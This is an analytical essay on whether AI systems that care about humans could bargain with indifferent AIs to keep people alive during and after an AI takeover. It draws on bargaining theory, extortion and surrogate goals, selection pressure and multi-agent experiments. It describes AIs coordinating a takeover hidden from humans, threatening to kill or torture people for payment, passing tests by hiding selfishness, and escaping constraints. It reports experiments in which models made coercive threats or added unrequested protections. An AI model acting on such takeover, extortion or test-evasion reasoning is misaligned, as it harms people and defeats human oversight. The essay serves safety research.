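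The theorem doesn't apply if the two ranges don't overlap. If everyone knew that the caring AI would give up at least 500 billionths and the bloc would lose at most 5, a transfer of 100 would benefit both, whatever the exact figures. A bargain among patient AIs could well be like this once the others were sure that one of them cared. A deal is harder to reach if they doubt that it cares at all, or if some of the AIs may be impatient.

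In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied shared projects that need everyone's consent, where each party knows only what the project is worth to itself. They found that the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as more parties join, even if the project is almost certainly worthwhile. Keeping humans alive could be such a project, because every AI able to kill them effectively has a veto.

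For example, suppose each of the nine indifferent AIs has a 10 percent chance of losing 200 billionths by sparing humans, perhaps because it has special plans for Earth, and otherwise loses only a ninth of a billionth. The caring AI would give up as much as 1,000 billionths, and the nine AIs' combined losses exceed that in fewer than one case in a thousand. But the caring AI can't tell which of them have large losses, so to be sure they all agree, it would have to offer each one 200 billionths. That adds up to 1,800 billionths, which is more than it would give up.

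If the caring AI can make each indifferent AI only one offer, it does best to offer all nine slightly more than the small loss. All nine accept only if none has the large loss, and the probability of that is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. With 99 indifferent AIs and large losses of 20 billionths instead of 200, the average total loss would be about the same, but the caring AI's best set of offers would succeed only about once in 500 attempts.

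AIs that could inspect one another's goals might avoid these failures, since both theorems assume that the parties have private information. An AI that would lose a lot would want to prove it to get more in return. The others could then conclude that any AI that refused inspection would probably lose little. The caring AI might have to give up more once the others knew how much it cared, but humans would survive.

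Inspection can also be dangerous, because an AI that reveals its code may expose weaknesses that a rival can attack, much as Japan would have done by revealing its plans. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton show that AIs can reach efficient outcomes by disclosing information conditionally, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An AI might reveal its goals only to AIs whose code rules out using the information against it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

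Even a perfect inspection would show only what an AI wants at that moment. If an AI expected compensation for its losses, it could first rewrite itself to really want Earth, and an inspector would correctly find that giving Earth up would be a large loss to it. An AI may also have no exact measure of how much it cares about humans, particularly if its care is a faint by-product of training.

### Deaths before a deal

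All of these obstacles take time to overcome, and many people could die in the meantime. Christiano thinks relatively weak AIs are especially dangerous during a takeover, because they might carry out threats to make humans back down, or be unable to ensure humans were harmless without killing them. Greenblatt adds that AIs with incomplete control might kill most people to strengthen their hold on power, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many. But he thinks an AI could sometimes benefit from killing fewer people, for instance if it still needed human allies.

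A late deal could still save some people in most of these cases, since Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself would seldom kill everyone. By then, though, the caring AI might be bargaining for only a small group of survivors.

A caring AI would have more influence if it bargained before a takeover. AIs that plan a takeover together need one another's help, so a caring AI could refuse to take part unless the others agreed to spare humans, and it could threaten to warn the humans. Neither threat would work once the takeover had succeeded. The AIs would therefore need to make an agreement that would still hold afterward, without the humans noticing.

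An AI that had scanned people's brains could still make a deal after those people had died. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and a caring AI could be a buyer too. Greenblatt guesses that running everyone as uploads would take about a trillionth of all resources, and storing the scans should take less. If a buyer would give an indifferent AI 100 billionths of all resources for the scans, storing them would be worthwhile even if the chance of finding a buyer was only 1 in 100,000. But the AI would have to scan people before they died, possibly in the middle of a war and before it had good brain-scanning technology. It might also ignore such a small opportunity.

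Whether the deal would save anyone depends on what counts as survival. Greenblatt would count some uploads as survivors, but not new humans that an AI later creates with no connection to anyone alive today. A caring AI might agree, or it might want people to go on living in their bodies and offer little for a deal that only preserved their scans.

Scans could make deaths more likely. If a caring AI will pay only for living people, an indifferent AI that expects payment has a reason to keep them alive. Once it has scans that the caring AI would accept instead, it can use the Earth without keeping people alive and sell the scans later. It could also run the scans in any conditions it liked, and threaten to run them in bad ones if the caring AI didn't pay.

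## Threats against humans to extract payment from AIs that care

Suppose one of the nine indifferent AIs has no use for Earth. Its industry is around other stars, and it would otherwise never come near people. If it learns that the caring AI would give up 1,000 billionths of all resources to save them, it can threaten to kill everyone unless the caring AI hands over resources.

In the earlier bargains, the other AIs wanted Earth's resources, and the caring AI compensated them for going without. An extortionist, by contrast, threatens harm that brings it no gain except the payment it extracts. The two differ in what they would do if no AI cared about humans. A rival that wanted Earth for its industry would use it, and people would die. An extortionist would leave people alone, because killing them would take some effort and nobody would pay to prevent it. The caring AI's willingness to pay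 therefore protects humans from the first rival and puts them in danger from the second.

A single AI might accept compensation for staying away from Earth, and then threaten to come back and hurt people unless it gets more.

### How much a threat could extract

Nash's original theory left threats out, but he added them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe his procedure for parties who can make side payments. Each side first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these declarations fix the disagreement point. They then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the gains over the disagreement point equally.

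Suppose that carrying out a threat would be as bad for the caring AI as losing 10 units of resources, and would cost the threatener 2 units. If the caring AI pays t instead, it does better than the disagreement point by 10 − t, and the threatener does better by t + 2. These gains are equal when

t = (10 − 2) / 2 = 4

Both sides end up 6 units better off than if the threat were carried out, but the caring AI is 4 units worse off than if nobody had threatened it. If carrying out the threat would harm the caring AI by h and the threatener by k, the payment is (h − k) / 2. When k is at least as large as h, the threatener gains nothing by making the threat.

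The caring AI can also make threats. If it could spend 1 unit to destroy 6 of the threatener's, it would lose 11 units if talks failed and the threatener would lose 8, so the payment would fall to 1.5.

In the earlier bargain with one bloc, the caring AI handed over 500.5 billionths of all resources. An extortionist that would have to use 1 billionth to kill everyone gets (1,000 − 1) / 2, or 499.5 billionths. An AI with no use for Earth could therefore extract almost as much as one that wants Earth and gives it up.

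The number of AIs that can carry out the threat also matters. In an earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), Kohlberg and Neyman consider a large population whose whole output depends on a regulator's approval. The regulator's power to refuse is worth about 25 percent of the output. If there are two regulators, their combined power is worth 42 percent when both must approve, but only 8.5 percent when approval from either is enough. Their formula gives a similar pattern for threats against humans.

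| Who can kill the humans | What the caring AI pays in total (billionths) |
|---|---|
| One AI | 499.5 |
| Any of nine AIs, acting alone | 899.1 |
| Nine AIs, but only if all of them take part | 99.9 |

Guards that could stop any single AI from reaching humans would therefore reduce what extortion earns, even if they couldn't stop all nine acting together.

These payments depend on the assumption that the threatener would carry out its threat. But once the caring AI has refused to pay, hurting people would only use up the threatener's resources. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which one player can reduce both players' payoffs to zero. A purely competitive analysis ignores this option because it hurts her too, and predicts payoffs of 1 for her and 5 for the other player. Nash's theory predicts 3 each, because the other player pays her not to use it. If using it reduced her own payoff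 to -1 instead of zero, she would get 2.5.

Which prediction fits AIs better depends on whether they can bind themselves to carry out threats. Code inspection could make their threats believable as well as their promises.

### The advantage of hiding care

A caring AI's payment rises by half a unit for each extra unit of harm it would feel. If the AI could convince the others that it would give up only 10 billionths for humans instead of 1,000, its payment to the extortionist would drop from 499.5 billionths to 4.5. If it hid its care completely, nobody would have a reason to threaten humans.

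But an AI can't bargain for humans while hiding that it cares about them. An AI that wanted Earth for its industry would expect nothing in return for leaving the planet alone, so it would take it. The caring AI could reveal itself only to the AIs that wanted Earth, but any of them could then threaten it or tell others. Whether it should hide depends on whether AIs that want Earth are more common than AIs that would make threats, and it may not know.

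### Outcomes worse than death

An extortionist does best with the threat that is worst for the caring AI and takes the fewest resources to carry out. That may be a threat of something worse than death. If the caring AI considered prolonged torture a hundred times as bad as death, a threat of torture could extract about 50,000 billionths, compared with 500 for a threat to kill. An AI with brain scans could also run many copies of each person, so the number of people alive wouldn't limit the threat.

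If both sides know everything and bargain as Nash's theory assumes, nobody carries out a threat. In practice, the threatener might wrongly expect the caring AI to give in, or might carry out the threat so that other AIs are frightened into giving in. The caring AI would consider even a 1 percent chance of the threatened torture as bad as certain death for everyone. So humans could be worse off with a caring AI in the population than with none.

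Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to harm humans, but his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions threats as one reason they could do so anyway. He includes a case where another system pays the AI to carry out the threats, and he thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* expresses more concern about threats in general. It warns that if nobody prevents them, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

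Current models can at least make threats of this form. In the coercion experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), three models threatened a named third party in 61 to 87 percent of transcripts.

### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is never to give in. If an extortionist knows that the caring AI will refuse, it can only waste resources by making a threat. This works if the extortionist responds to incentives and learns of the policy before committing to a threat. If it has already committed to punishing any refusal, the AI still refuses, the extortionist carries out its threat, and people suffer. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the risks of large-scale suffering, warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a policy that makes threateners worse off also gives them a reason to punish AIs that adopt it. They would do this by harming whatever those AIs care about most.

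The caring AI also has to refuse extortion while still being willing to pay compensation. If it never paid anyone to spare humans, an AI that wanted Earth would use the planet anyway. Baumann thinks distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the line is blurred even among people, who accept some threats, such as criminal prosecution, as legitimate. An extortionist could also disguise a threat as a trade by drawing up plans for factories on Earth that it never meant to build.

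A test for extortion would have to be very accurate. Suppose the caring AI pays 500 billionths to any AI that seems to want Earth and refuses the rest, and a refused extortionist spends 1 billionth on carrying out its threat. Extortion is then profitable if more than about one attempt in 500 gets past the test.

The caring AI could make extortion less profitable by limiting what it pays. With a limit of 2 billionths, it could still compensate a rival that lost 1 billionth by leaving Earth alone, but an extortionist would have to get past the test more than a third of the time to profit. However, a rival with larger losses, or one that had committed itself to demanding an equal split, might reject the offer and use Earth anyway. A limit works best if the caring AI knows roughly what the others would lose.

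### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal aims to make failed threats harmless. It appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering. In his example, Alice expects death threats from Bob, so she changes her goals to also care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere.

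A caring AI could protect humans in the same way by adopting a harmless surrogate goal and treating threats against that goal as seriously as threats against people. The AI would still lose resources to extortionists, who would grow richer.

The threatener has to believe that the new goal is real, or it will go on threatening humans. Baumann notes that once Alice has adopted the goal, she has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who learns of it can threaten it. He therefore thinks it would be easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI from the start.

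Threatening the surrogate must also be about as attractive as threatening humans. Suppose again that the caring AI would lose 10 if humans were harmed, and that harming them would cost the threatener 2, so that a threat earns 4. If the surrogate threat costs 3 to carry out, it earns only 3.5, so the threatener will prefer to threaten humans. The caring AI could fix this by caring more about the surrogate, but it may not know the threatener's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), also by Baumann, examines this problem. If the surrogate threat might cost anything from 2 to 5, the caring AI must value the surrogate at 13 or more to be sure of drawing the threat away from humans. A threatener whose cost was 2 would then earn 5.5 instead of 4, which makes extortion more tempting.

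Several caring AIs would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, because a threat against humans puts pressure on all of them at once. If each adopted a different surrogate, an extortionist might do better by threatening humans than by threatening any one surrogate. But an AI might prefer an unusual surrogate that few others would threaten, and Baumann sees no obvious way to get everyone to choose compatible ones.

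Yudkowsky has argued that a similar idea fails because an AI that came to care about the sphere would have a reason to protect it with yet another surrogate. Baumann thinks the AI could avoid this by also wanting to keep its new goals, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person whom a language model is advising or acting for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

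Simply telling the model to do this worked badly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate prompts. With the prompts, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated that threat into the ordinary one, then responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model.

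The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested only the target's response. They don't show whether a threatener would believe the target had the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, so the researchers had to change the prompts to get more varied responses.

Baumann suggests that an AI could first adopt a surrogate goal and then a policy of refusing to give in to threats. Any punishment for refusing would then fall on the surrogate, as long as threateners had already accepted it as a target.

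### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never do this alone, because swerving is always better for that driver, but conceding produces the largest combined payoff.

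The drivers agree to play with tokens first and let the tokens determine what they really do. If only the first driver's token shows "dare", the second driver concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both tokens show "dare", the drivers crash with a probability of 5 in 12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve and should choose the same way. They do at least as well in every case and crash less often.

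Extortion is harder to improve in this way. In the earlier example, the caring AI and the threatener get 0 and 0 if there is no threat, −4 and 4 if the caring AI pays, and −10 and −2 if it refuses and the threatener harms humans. In the first two outcomes, neither side can gain unless the other loses, so a safe improvement must leave those payoffs unchanged. To preserve each side's incentives, it must also multiply all of that side's payoffs by the same positive number and add the same constant. If that leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves the third unchanged too. Surrogate goals avoid this obstacle by changing what the caring AI wants.

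Another way around this is to sell an outsider a contract that depends on the tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can do this, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. In the extortion example, the two AIs could agree that if the tokens show a refused threat, nobody harms humans, and the caring AI pays a third AI 10 while the threatener pays it 2. If the third AI expects this to happen a tenth of the time, the contract is worth 1.2 to it, so it could pay the two AIs that amount in advance for them to split.

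| What the tokens show | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| A threat, and the caring AI pays | −4 and 4 | −3.4 and 4.6 |
| A threat, and the caring AI refuses | −10 and −2, with humans harmed | −9.4 and −1.4, with humans unharmed |

Both AIs are 0.6 better off in every case and humans are safe, but the AIs' incentives are the same as before, so extortion is just as profitable.

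The contract is demanding for the threatener, which must agree to the scheme before it knows how the tokens will fall and then keep its promise to leave humans alone. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the parties can verify afterward, which may be easier to arrange than reading another AI's code in advance. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a setting in which each AI submits a program that replaces a wasteful outcome with one better for everyone, but only if the other AI's program does the same.

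The third AI also has a reason to provoke threats and discourage payment, because it receives 12 whenever the caring AI refuses a threat. If the others foresaw this, they might not trust it enough to sign.

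## Whether care survives competition among AIs

After a caring AI makes a deal to keep humans alive, it still has to live alongside AIs that devote no resources to them. Those AIs might slowly outgrow it, or its own successors might stop caring about humans. A bargaining position strong enough to save humans in the first year could be far too weak a thousand years later.

In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a very simple model that leaves this problem out. In the model, any superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of turning out aligned with human values. If there is only one, humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will get about a tenth of all resources. Humans then survive and get roughly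 that share, which anyone who dislikes risk would prefer to a 10 percent chance of getting everything.

Mohseni reads this reply as suggesting that a single well-aligned AI is enough, and he disagrees. Cappelen and colleagues don't quite claim that, since their model has a population of AIs with a steady proportion of aligned ones. They list three ways it could go wrong. The AIs might fight. Misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned AIs around. Aligned AIs might also be less capable than the others, an "alignment tax" that would weaken their bargaining position. They find it hard to say whether one AI or many would be safer.

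Each AI's chance of being aligned also approximates the proportion that will be aligned only if there are many independent AIs. With only five, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 59 percent chance that none is. Even if a tenth of the AIs start out aligned, the model doesn't show that they will still have a tenth of the resources later.

### Waiting for another AI to give

Human welfare is a shared good among the AIs that care about it, which is why each would prefer that another one gave. To work out who does give, Mohseni applies a result that the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published in 1986. In his model, giving a little more is worthwhile for an AI only if

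α × u′(X) > (1 − α) × κ

As before, α is the AI's alignment and κ is its capability. X is the total share that humans get from all the AIs, and u′(X) is how much a little more would add to the human payoff, which is the same whichever AI gives it. So if giving is worthwhile for one AI, it is even more worthwhile for every AI with a higher α, and those AIs will already have given everything they have.

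The table shows an example in which κ is 10 and humans need 1 percent of all resources to match their pre-AI baseline.

| α | Share of all resources it holds | Share it wants humans to have | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 3.7% | 1%, which is all it has |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.5% | Nothing |
| 0 | 69% | None | Nothing |

Humans get 2.3 percent, well above the baseline. But the AI that cares most has nothing left to invest, while the indifferent AIs can invest everything. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the most caring AI soon holds a smaller share and gives less. The AI with an α of 0.5 makes up the difference, which slows its growth. If the human share falls below 1.5 percent, the third AI starts to give too.

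Mohseni proves that this can't go on indefinitely. If even one AI with resources cares less than a lone AI would need to, the human share falls to the pre-AI baseline or below in finite time. In the example, a lone AI would need an α of about 0.21, and the indifferent AIs have an α of zero. He notes an exception for AIs that all have the same alignment, since they could give the same fraction and keep the human share steady.

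Survival is closer to all or nothing, and a single AI may be able to pay for all of it. The risk is then that every caring AI waits for another to pay. Suppose several AIs would each give up v to save humans, any one of them could make the whole payment t, and they all have to decide at once without talking. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n such AIs reason in the same way, each holds back with some probability, and the chance that none of them pays is

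(t / v)^(n / (n − 1))

Suppose v is 1,000 billionths of all resources. If the payment is only 1 billionth, the chance that nobody pays is one in a million with two caring AIs and about one in 2,000 with ten. If an indifferent bloc has bargained the payment up to 500 billionths, that chance rises to 25 percent with two and 46 percent with ten. Free riding therefore threatens human survival mainly when the other AIs demand much more than their losses. Caring AIs that could talk and sign contracts would have little trouble avoiding free riding.

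### How indifferent AIs could take over a population

Selection could erode care even if the caring AIs shared the burden fairly. Mohseni considers two variants of AI that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves humans a fraction x of its resources. An indifferent variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has. The caring variant keeps 1 − x and the indifferent one keeps 1 − σq on average, so indifferent AIs spread whenever

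σq < x

Mohseni's monitors include anything that imposes a loss on an AI for being misaligned, such as a developer that retires it or customers who leave.

If the monitors are themselves caring AIs from the same population, they become scarcer as indifferent AIs spread. Let z be the indifferent share of the population, and let q now be the chance of detection when every other AI cares. The actual chance of detection is then q(1 − z), and the two variants grow equally fast when

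z = 1 − x / (σq)

Suppose caring AIs leave humans 5 percent, an AI that gets caught loses 40 percent, and q is 50 percent. The expected sanction then starts at 20 percent, so the tipping point is 1 − 0.05 / 0.2, or 75 percent. Indifferent AIs die out if they make up less than three-quarters of the population and take over if they make up more.

The ten-AI scenario is already past this point, because nine of the ten AIs don't care about humans. Those nine would also have no obvious reason to let the tenth punish them for it. Such sanctions are more likely to help before a takeover, when humans and aligned AIs can still remove misaligned ones.

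Outcomes for humans can worsen over time even if most AIs care about them at the start. Mohseni simulates a population in which 80 percent of the AIs have an α of 0.99 or more and only 1 percent are indifferent. During the simulation, AIs become a thousand times as capable, need humans less, bargain harder and become harder to inspect. The average human payoff falls below the pre-AI baseline 75 percent of the way through without selection, 68 percent of the way through with slow selection, and 29 percent of the way through with fast selection. The timing depends on settings that Mohseni chose for illustration, so it isn't a forecast.

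### A share of the future or a fixed amount

These results concern the pre-AI baseline, and in the examples humans need a noticeable share of all resources to reach it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. An AI that gave up so little would grow almost as fast as its rivals.

The race can also last for only about 120 doublings of energy use. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and 10²³ stars like the Sun, the high end of Ord's range, would produce about 2 × 10³⁶ times as much. The table shows what would happen over those doublings to a caring AI that starts with 10 percent of all resources, if nobody punishes the indifferent AIs. The last column gives the tipping point if sanctions are as strong as in the example above.

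| Fraction of its growth that the caring AI gives up | Its share after 120 doublings, without sanctions | Tipping point with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 2 parts in a trillion | None, since indifferent AIs always spread |
| 5% | 0.17% | 75% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 95% |
| A millionth | 10%, less one part in 13,000 | 99.9995% |
| A hundred-millionth | 10%, less one part in 1.3 million | 99.999995% |

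In the last row, humans get a billionth of all resources, since the caring AI holds only a tenth of the total. Selection would ruin an AI that kept giving humans 30 percent of its growth, but would barely affect one that gave them only enough to survive.

Even the last row overstates the problem, because it assumes that the human share grows with the economy. If the caring AI only wants to preserve Earth, it can set the planet aside once and invest everything else. Suppose it starts with 10 percent of all resources and has to set aside half. The remaining 5 percent grows as fast as everyone else's holdings, so the AI still has about 5 percent at the end.

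The exception is the early years, when nearly all industry is still on Earth and the land, water and cooling that people need could be a large share of everything the AIs have. If people needed 5 percent of all resources, a caring AI with only 3 percent couldn't provide it. It would also quickly fall behind if it paused alone in a race. If the caring AI gets through this period with its holdings intact, selection is a much greater threat to humans' quality of life than to their survival.

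### Natural selection and domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a broader version of the selection argument. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Developers adapt AIs to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do well, so Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three.

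Hendrycks gives the example of companies that tell their AIs not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An AI with the weaker rule has more options and will generally do better, so companies will use more AIs like it. He calls such AIs selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

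Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would help humans. Animals that meet repeatedly may return favours, but humans would have little to offer far more capable AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group of only AIs would beat one that had to support humans. All three mechanisms could make AIs loyal to one another and exclude humans.

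The argument is strongest for traits that make a large difference to growth, such as a willingness to deceive customers or seize power. A willingness to leave one planet alone makes very little difference to growth once AIs have spread beyond it. Hendrycks warns that AIs could outcompete humans and be what survives, but he also describes humans as becoming "a displaced, second-class species", which would still be alive.

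However, a trait can disappear without being a disadvantage. If care for humans has almost no effect on how fast an AI grows, selection will neither remove it nor restore it if it is lost. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of losing its care by accident, only about 37 percent of lineages would still have it after 100 generations. For a lineage to have an even chance of keeping it for a million generations, the risk of loss could be no more than about one in 1.4 million per generation. That is possible because software can copy itself exactly, but an AI that redesigns itself also makes changes, and those could remove its care.

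In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that AI development technically meets the conditions for natural selection but is more like domestication, in which people breed animals for traits they like instead of leaving them to compete for survival. Developers can plan ahead and choose obedient, unaggressive AIs, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine*, written for general readers, Boudry (2025) says the crucial question in deciding whether to fear a superhuman machine is whether it evolved through natural selection.

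Domestication works only as well as the tests used to select AIs, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks compares AI testing to the American emissions tests that Volkswagen's cars passed by running their engines differently during the test. An AI that hid its selfishness during testing would also pass, and developers would make more copies of it.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. A takeover would put AIs in roughly that position. Boudry and Friederich's reply is therefore mostly relevant to how many AIs care about humans when the takeover happens, and less to whether they keep caring afterward.

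Even without human supervision, AIs wouldn't necessarily evolve as blindly as wild animals, because a superintelligent AI would probably design its successors deliberately. One that cared about humans would want its successors to care too, and it could select for that trait, as developers might have done before. To succeed, it would have to solve the alignment problem for its successors and resist building a more effective one that it trusted less. That temptation would be greatest in a close race, when the AI would also have the least time to check whether its successors cared.

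### When fairly nice AIs have less nice descendants

A 2025 forum essay, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, applies the selection argument to human survival. It makes the optimistic assumptions that AI improves smoothly and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment or builds extremely robust safeguards early on. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would still die within 10 to 80 years, die out more gradually, or become uploads without clearly having agreed to it. Others might have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like. Some of these outcomes would count as survival by a generous standard, but most would not be what people hope for.

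In the essay's scenario, the first AIs protect Earth and can expand elsewhere without harming anyone. Some want more resources than others, and those that take more leave more descendants, which also want more. Eventually no unused material is left in the solar system, and AIs that don't care about Earth have become powerful enough to take it.

AIs under selection pressure have little reason to take Earth in particular. It has about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, so an AI that used it would gain only a small, one-time advantage over its rivals. But as with Earth's sunlight, even a slight gain is enough reason for an indifferent AI to take it if nobody stops it. Selection matters here mainly because it could remove the AIs that would have stopped the indifferent ones.

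The location of the caring AIs' resources could therefore matter more than the amount. An AI that held a tenth of the reachable galaxies might still be unable to defend Earth if its rivals were stronger in the solar system. A caring AI that expected this could offer distant resources in exchange for a stronger position near Earth. The other AIs might accept if they cared only about their total resources.

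The essay concedes that superintelligent AIs would probably foresee the problem and might agree on a permanent safeguard, which it would count as a solution. Its argument is that they might agree too late. AIs may think so fast that a year's delay is equivalent to hundreds or thousands of years, in which many generations could pass. The AIs that still care about humans would have to act while they are strong enough to get the others to agree.

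### Fixing the terms early

With a binding agreement, human survival would no longer depend on care lasting forever. Some AIs would have to care when the agreement was made, but their descendants could become indifferent without endangering anyone, as long as something still enforced the terms. The agreement would only need to keep AIs away from Earth and stop them from harming people, so they could still evolve and compete elsewhere.

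An AI that expected its bargaining power to fall would do best to agree on terms quickly. Mohseni similarly argues that humans should build devices that bind AI while they can still halt its development, because a commitment reflects each side's bargaining power when they make it. Such a device also has to keep binding a party that may later be clever enough to get around it.

He doubts that institutions can replace alignment, because somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, whether it cares about humans matters. If the enforcement is a constraint inside each AI, that is a form of alignment. This objection is weaker for survival than for human welfare in general, because an enforcer would need only a narrow and fairly simple goal, such as keeping other AIs away from Earth. It could also avoid competing for resources or building successors, which would give selection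 less chance to change it. But it would have to remain strong enough to deter AIs that did grow.

The AIs could enforce the agreement together instead of relying on one enforcer. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperating AIs band together against any that try to dominate or exploit the rest. He warns that it works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that the group might collude against humans. Even if the AIs started out equal, differences in growth could upset the balance. If one of ten equal AIs grew 3 percent faster than the other nine, it would become stronger than all of them together after about 106 doublings, which is within the 120 available. The agreement might therefore have to limit how far any one AI can pull ahead, which would be a much greater sacrifice for an ambitious AI than leaving Earth alone.

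The bargain would also have to bind AIs that don't exist yet. Each party would need to build successors that honour the terms, and the other parties would need to check those successors. Hendrycks expects evolution to favour AIs that escape constraints which make them less competitive. Selection against this constraint should be weak if keeping it means giving up only a billionth of all resources, but an enforcer that checked new AIs too rarely could still miss one that had lost the constraint by accident.

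If the caring AI handed over resources in instalments, the others would have a continuing reason to keep humans alive, but only while it still cared and had resources to give. It could instead give the enforcer the full amount at the start, to pass on gradually while people are alive. In the earlier bargain with nine separate AIs, each was to receive about 100 billionths of all resources for giving up a ninth of a billionth. The enforcer could distribute nearly all of that and hold back a fifth of a billionth for each AI indefinitely, giving that AI a small return every year that humans survived. If the AIs were patient, the prospect of losing that return could outweigh what they would gain by using Earth, even if no AI still cared about humans.

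## What groups of present AI agents do

No published experiment seems to test directly whether AIs that care about someone can secure that person's safety by bargaining with AIs that don't. A direct test would need several AI agents, which are models that can act by themselves, for example by running programs or sending messages. The agents would have different goals and would bargain over the welfare of people whom only some of them valued. They would also need resources they wanted to keep and a way to make binding deals.

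Researchers have tested parts of this question separately, usually with agents that had no lasting resources and played assigned roles. Outside these experiments, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, and a few of them objected.

### Giving something up for another agent

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models act as if the welfare of other AIs matters. They put five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings where one model's choices affected another. In one setting, the acting agent had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent arrived and couldn't get anything done unless the first gave up some of its place in the queue. Grok was the most willing to do so, followed by GPT, but the most and least willing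 models differed by only 17 percentage points.

In another setting, the acting agent gave a coding task to an AI subagent that it managed. An automated reviewer then posted abusive comments on the subagent's work. The manager could comfort the subagent or report the reviewer. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the manager comforted the subagent in 43 percent of trials, but no model reported the reviewer in more than 10 percent of its trials.

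Reporting the reviewer is closer to what a caring AI would have to do for humans, because it means dealing with the party that causes the harm. It also took very little effort, so the low rate of reporting fits Greenblatt's worry that AIs might never get round to acting on a small concern. But the models may have thought that rude comments weren't worth reporting.

Agents may also be more likely to help an agent they are responsible for. Claude, Gemini and GPT offered support in only 14 percent of trials when they saw messages from an agent they didn't manage that was struggling with a difficult proof. Nobody would have put the AIs in charge of human welfare after a takeover, so the lower figure may be the better guide. It is more encouraging that Claude helped more when helping took less away from its own work, since keeping humans alive might take very little.

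Cassel and colleagues also asked the models to build experiments that could distress the AIs being studied, for instance by giving them impossible tasks. Some models added protections nobody had requested.

| Protection added to experiments with impossible tasks | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way for the subject to leave | 29% | 18% | 2% |
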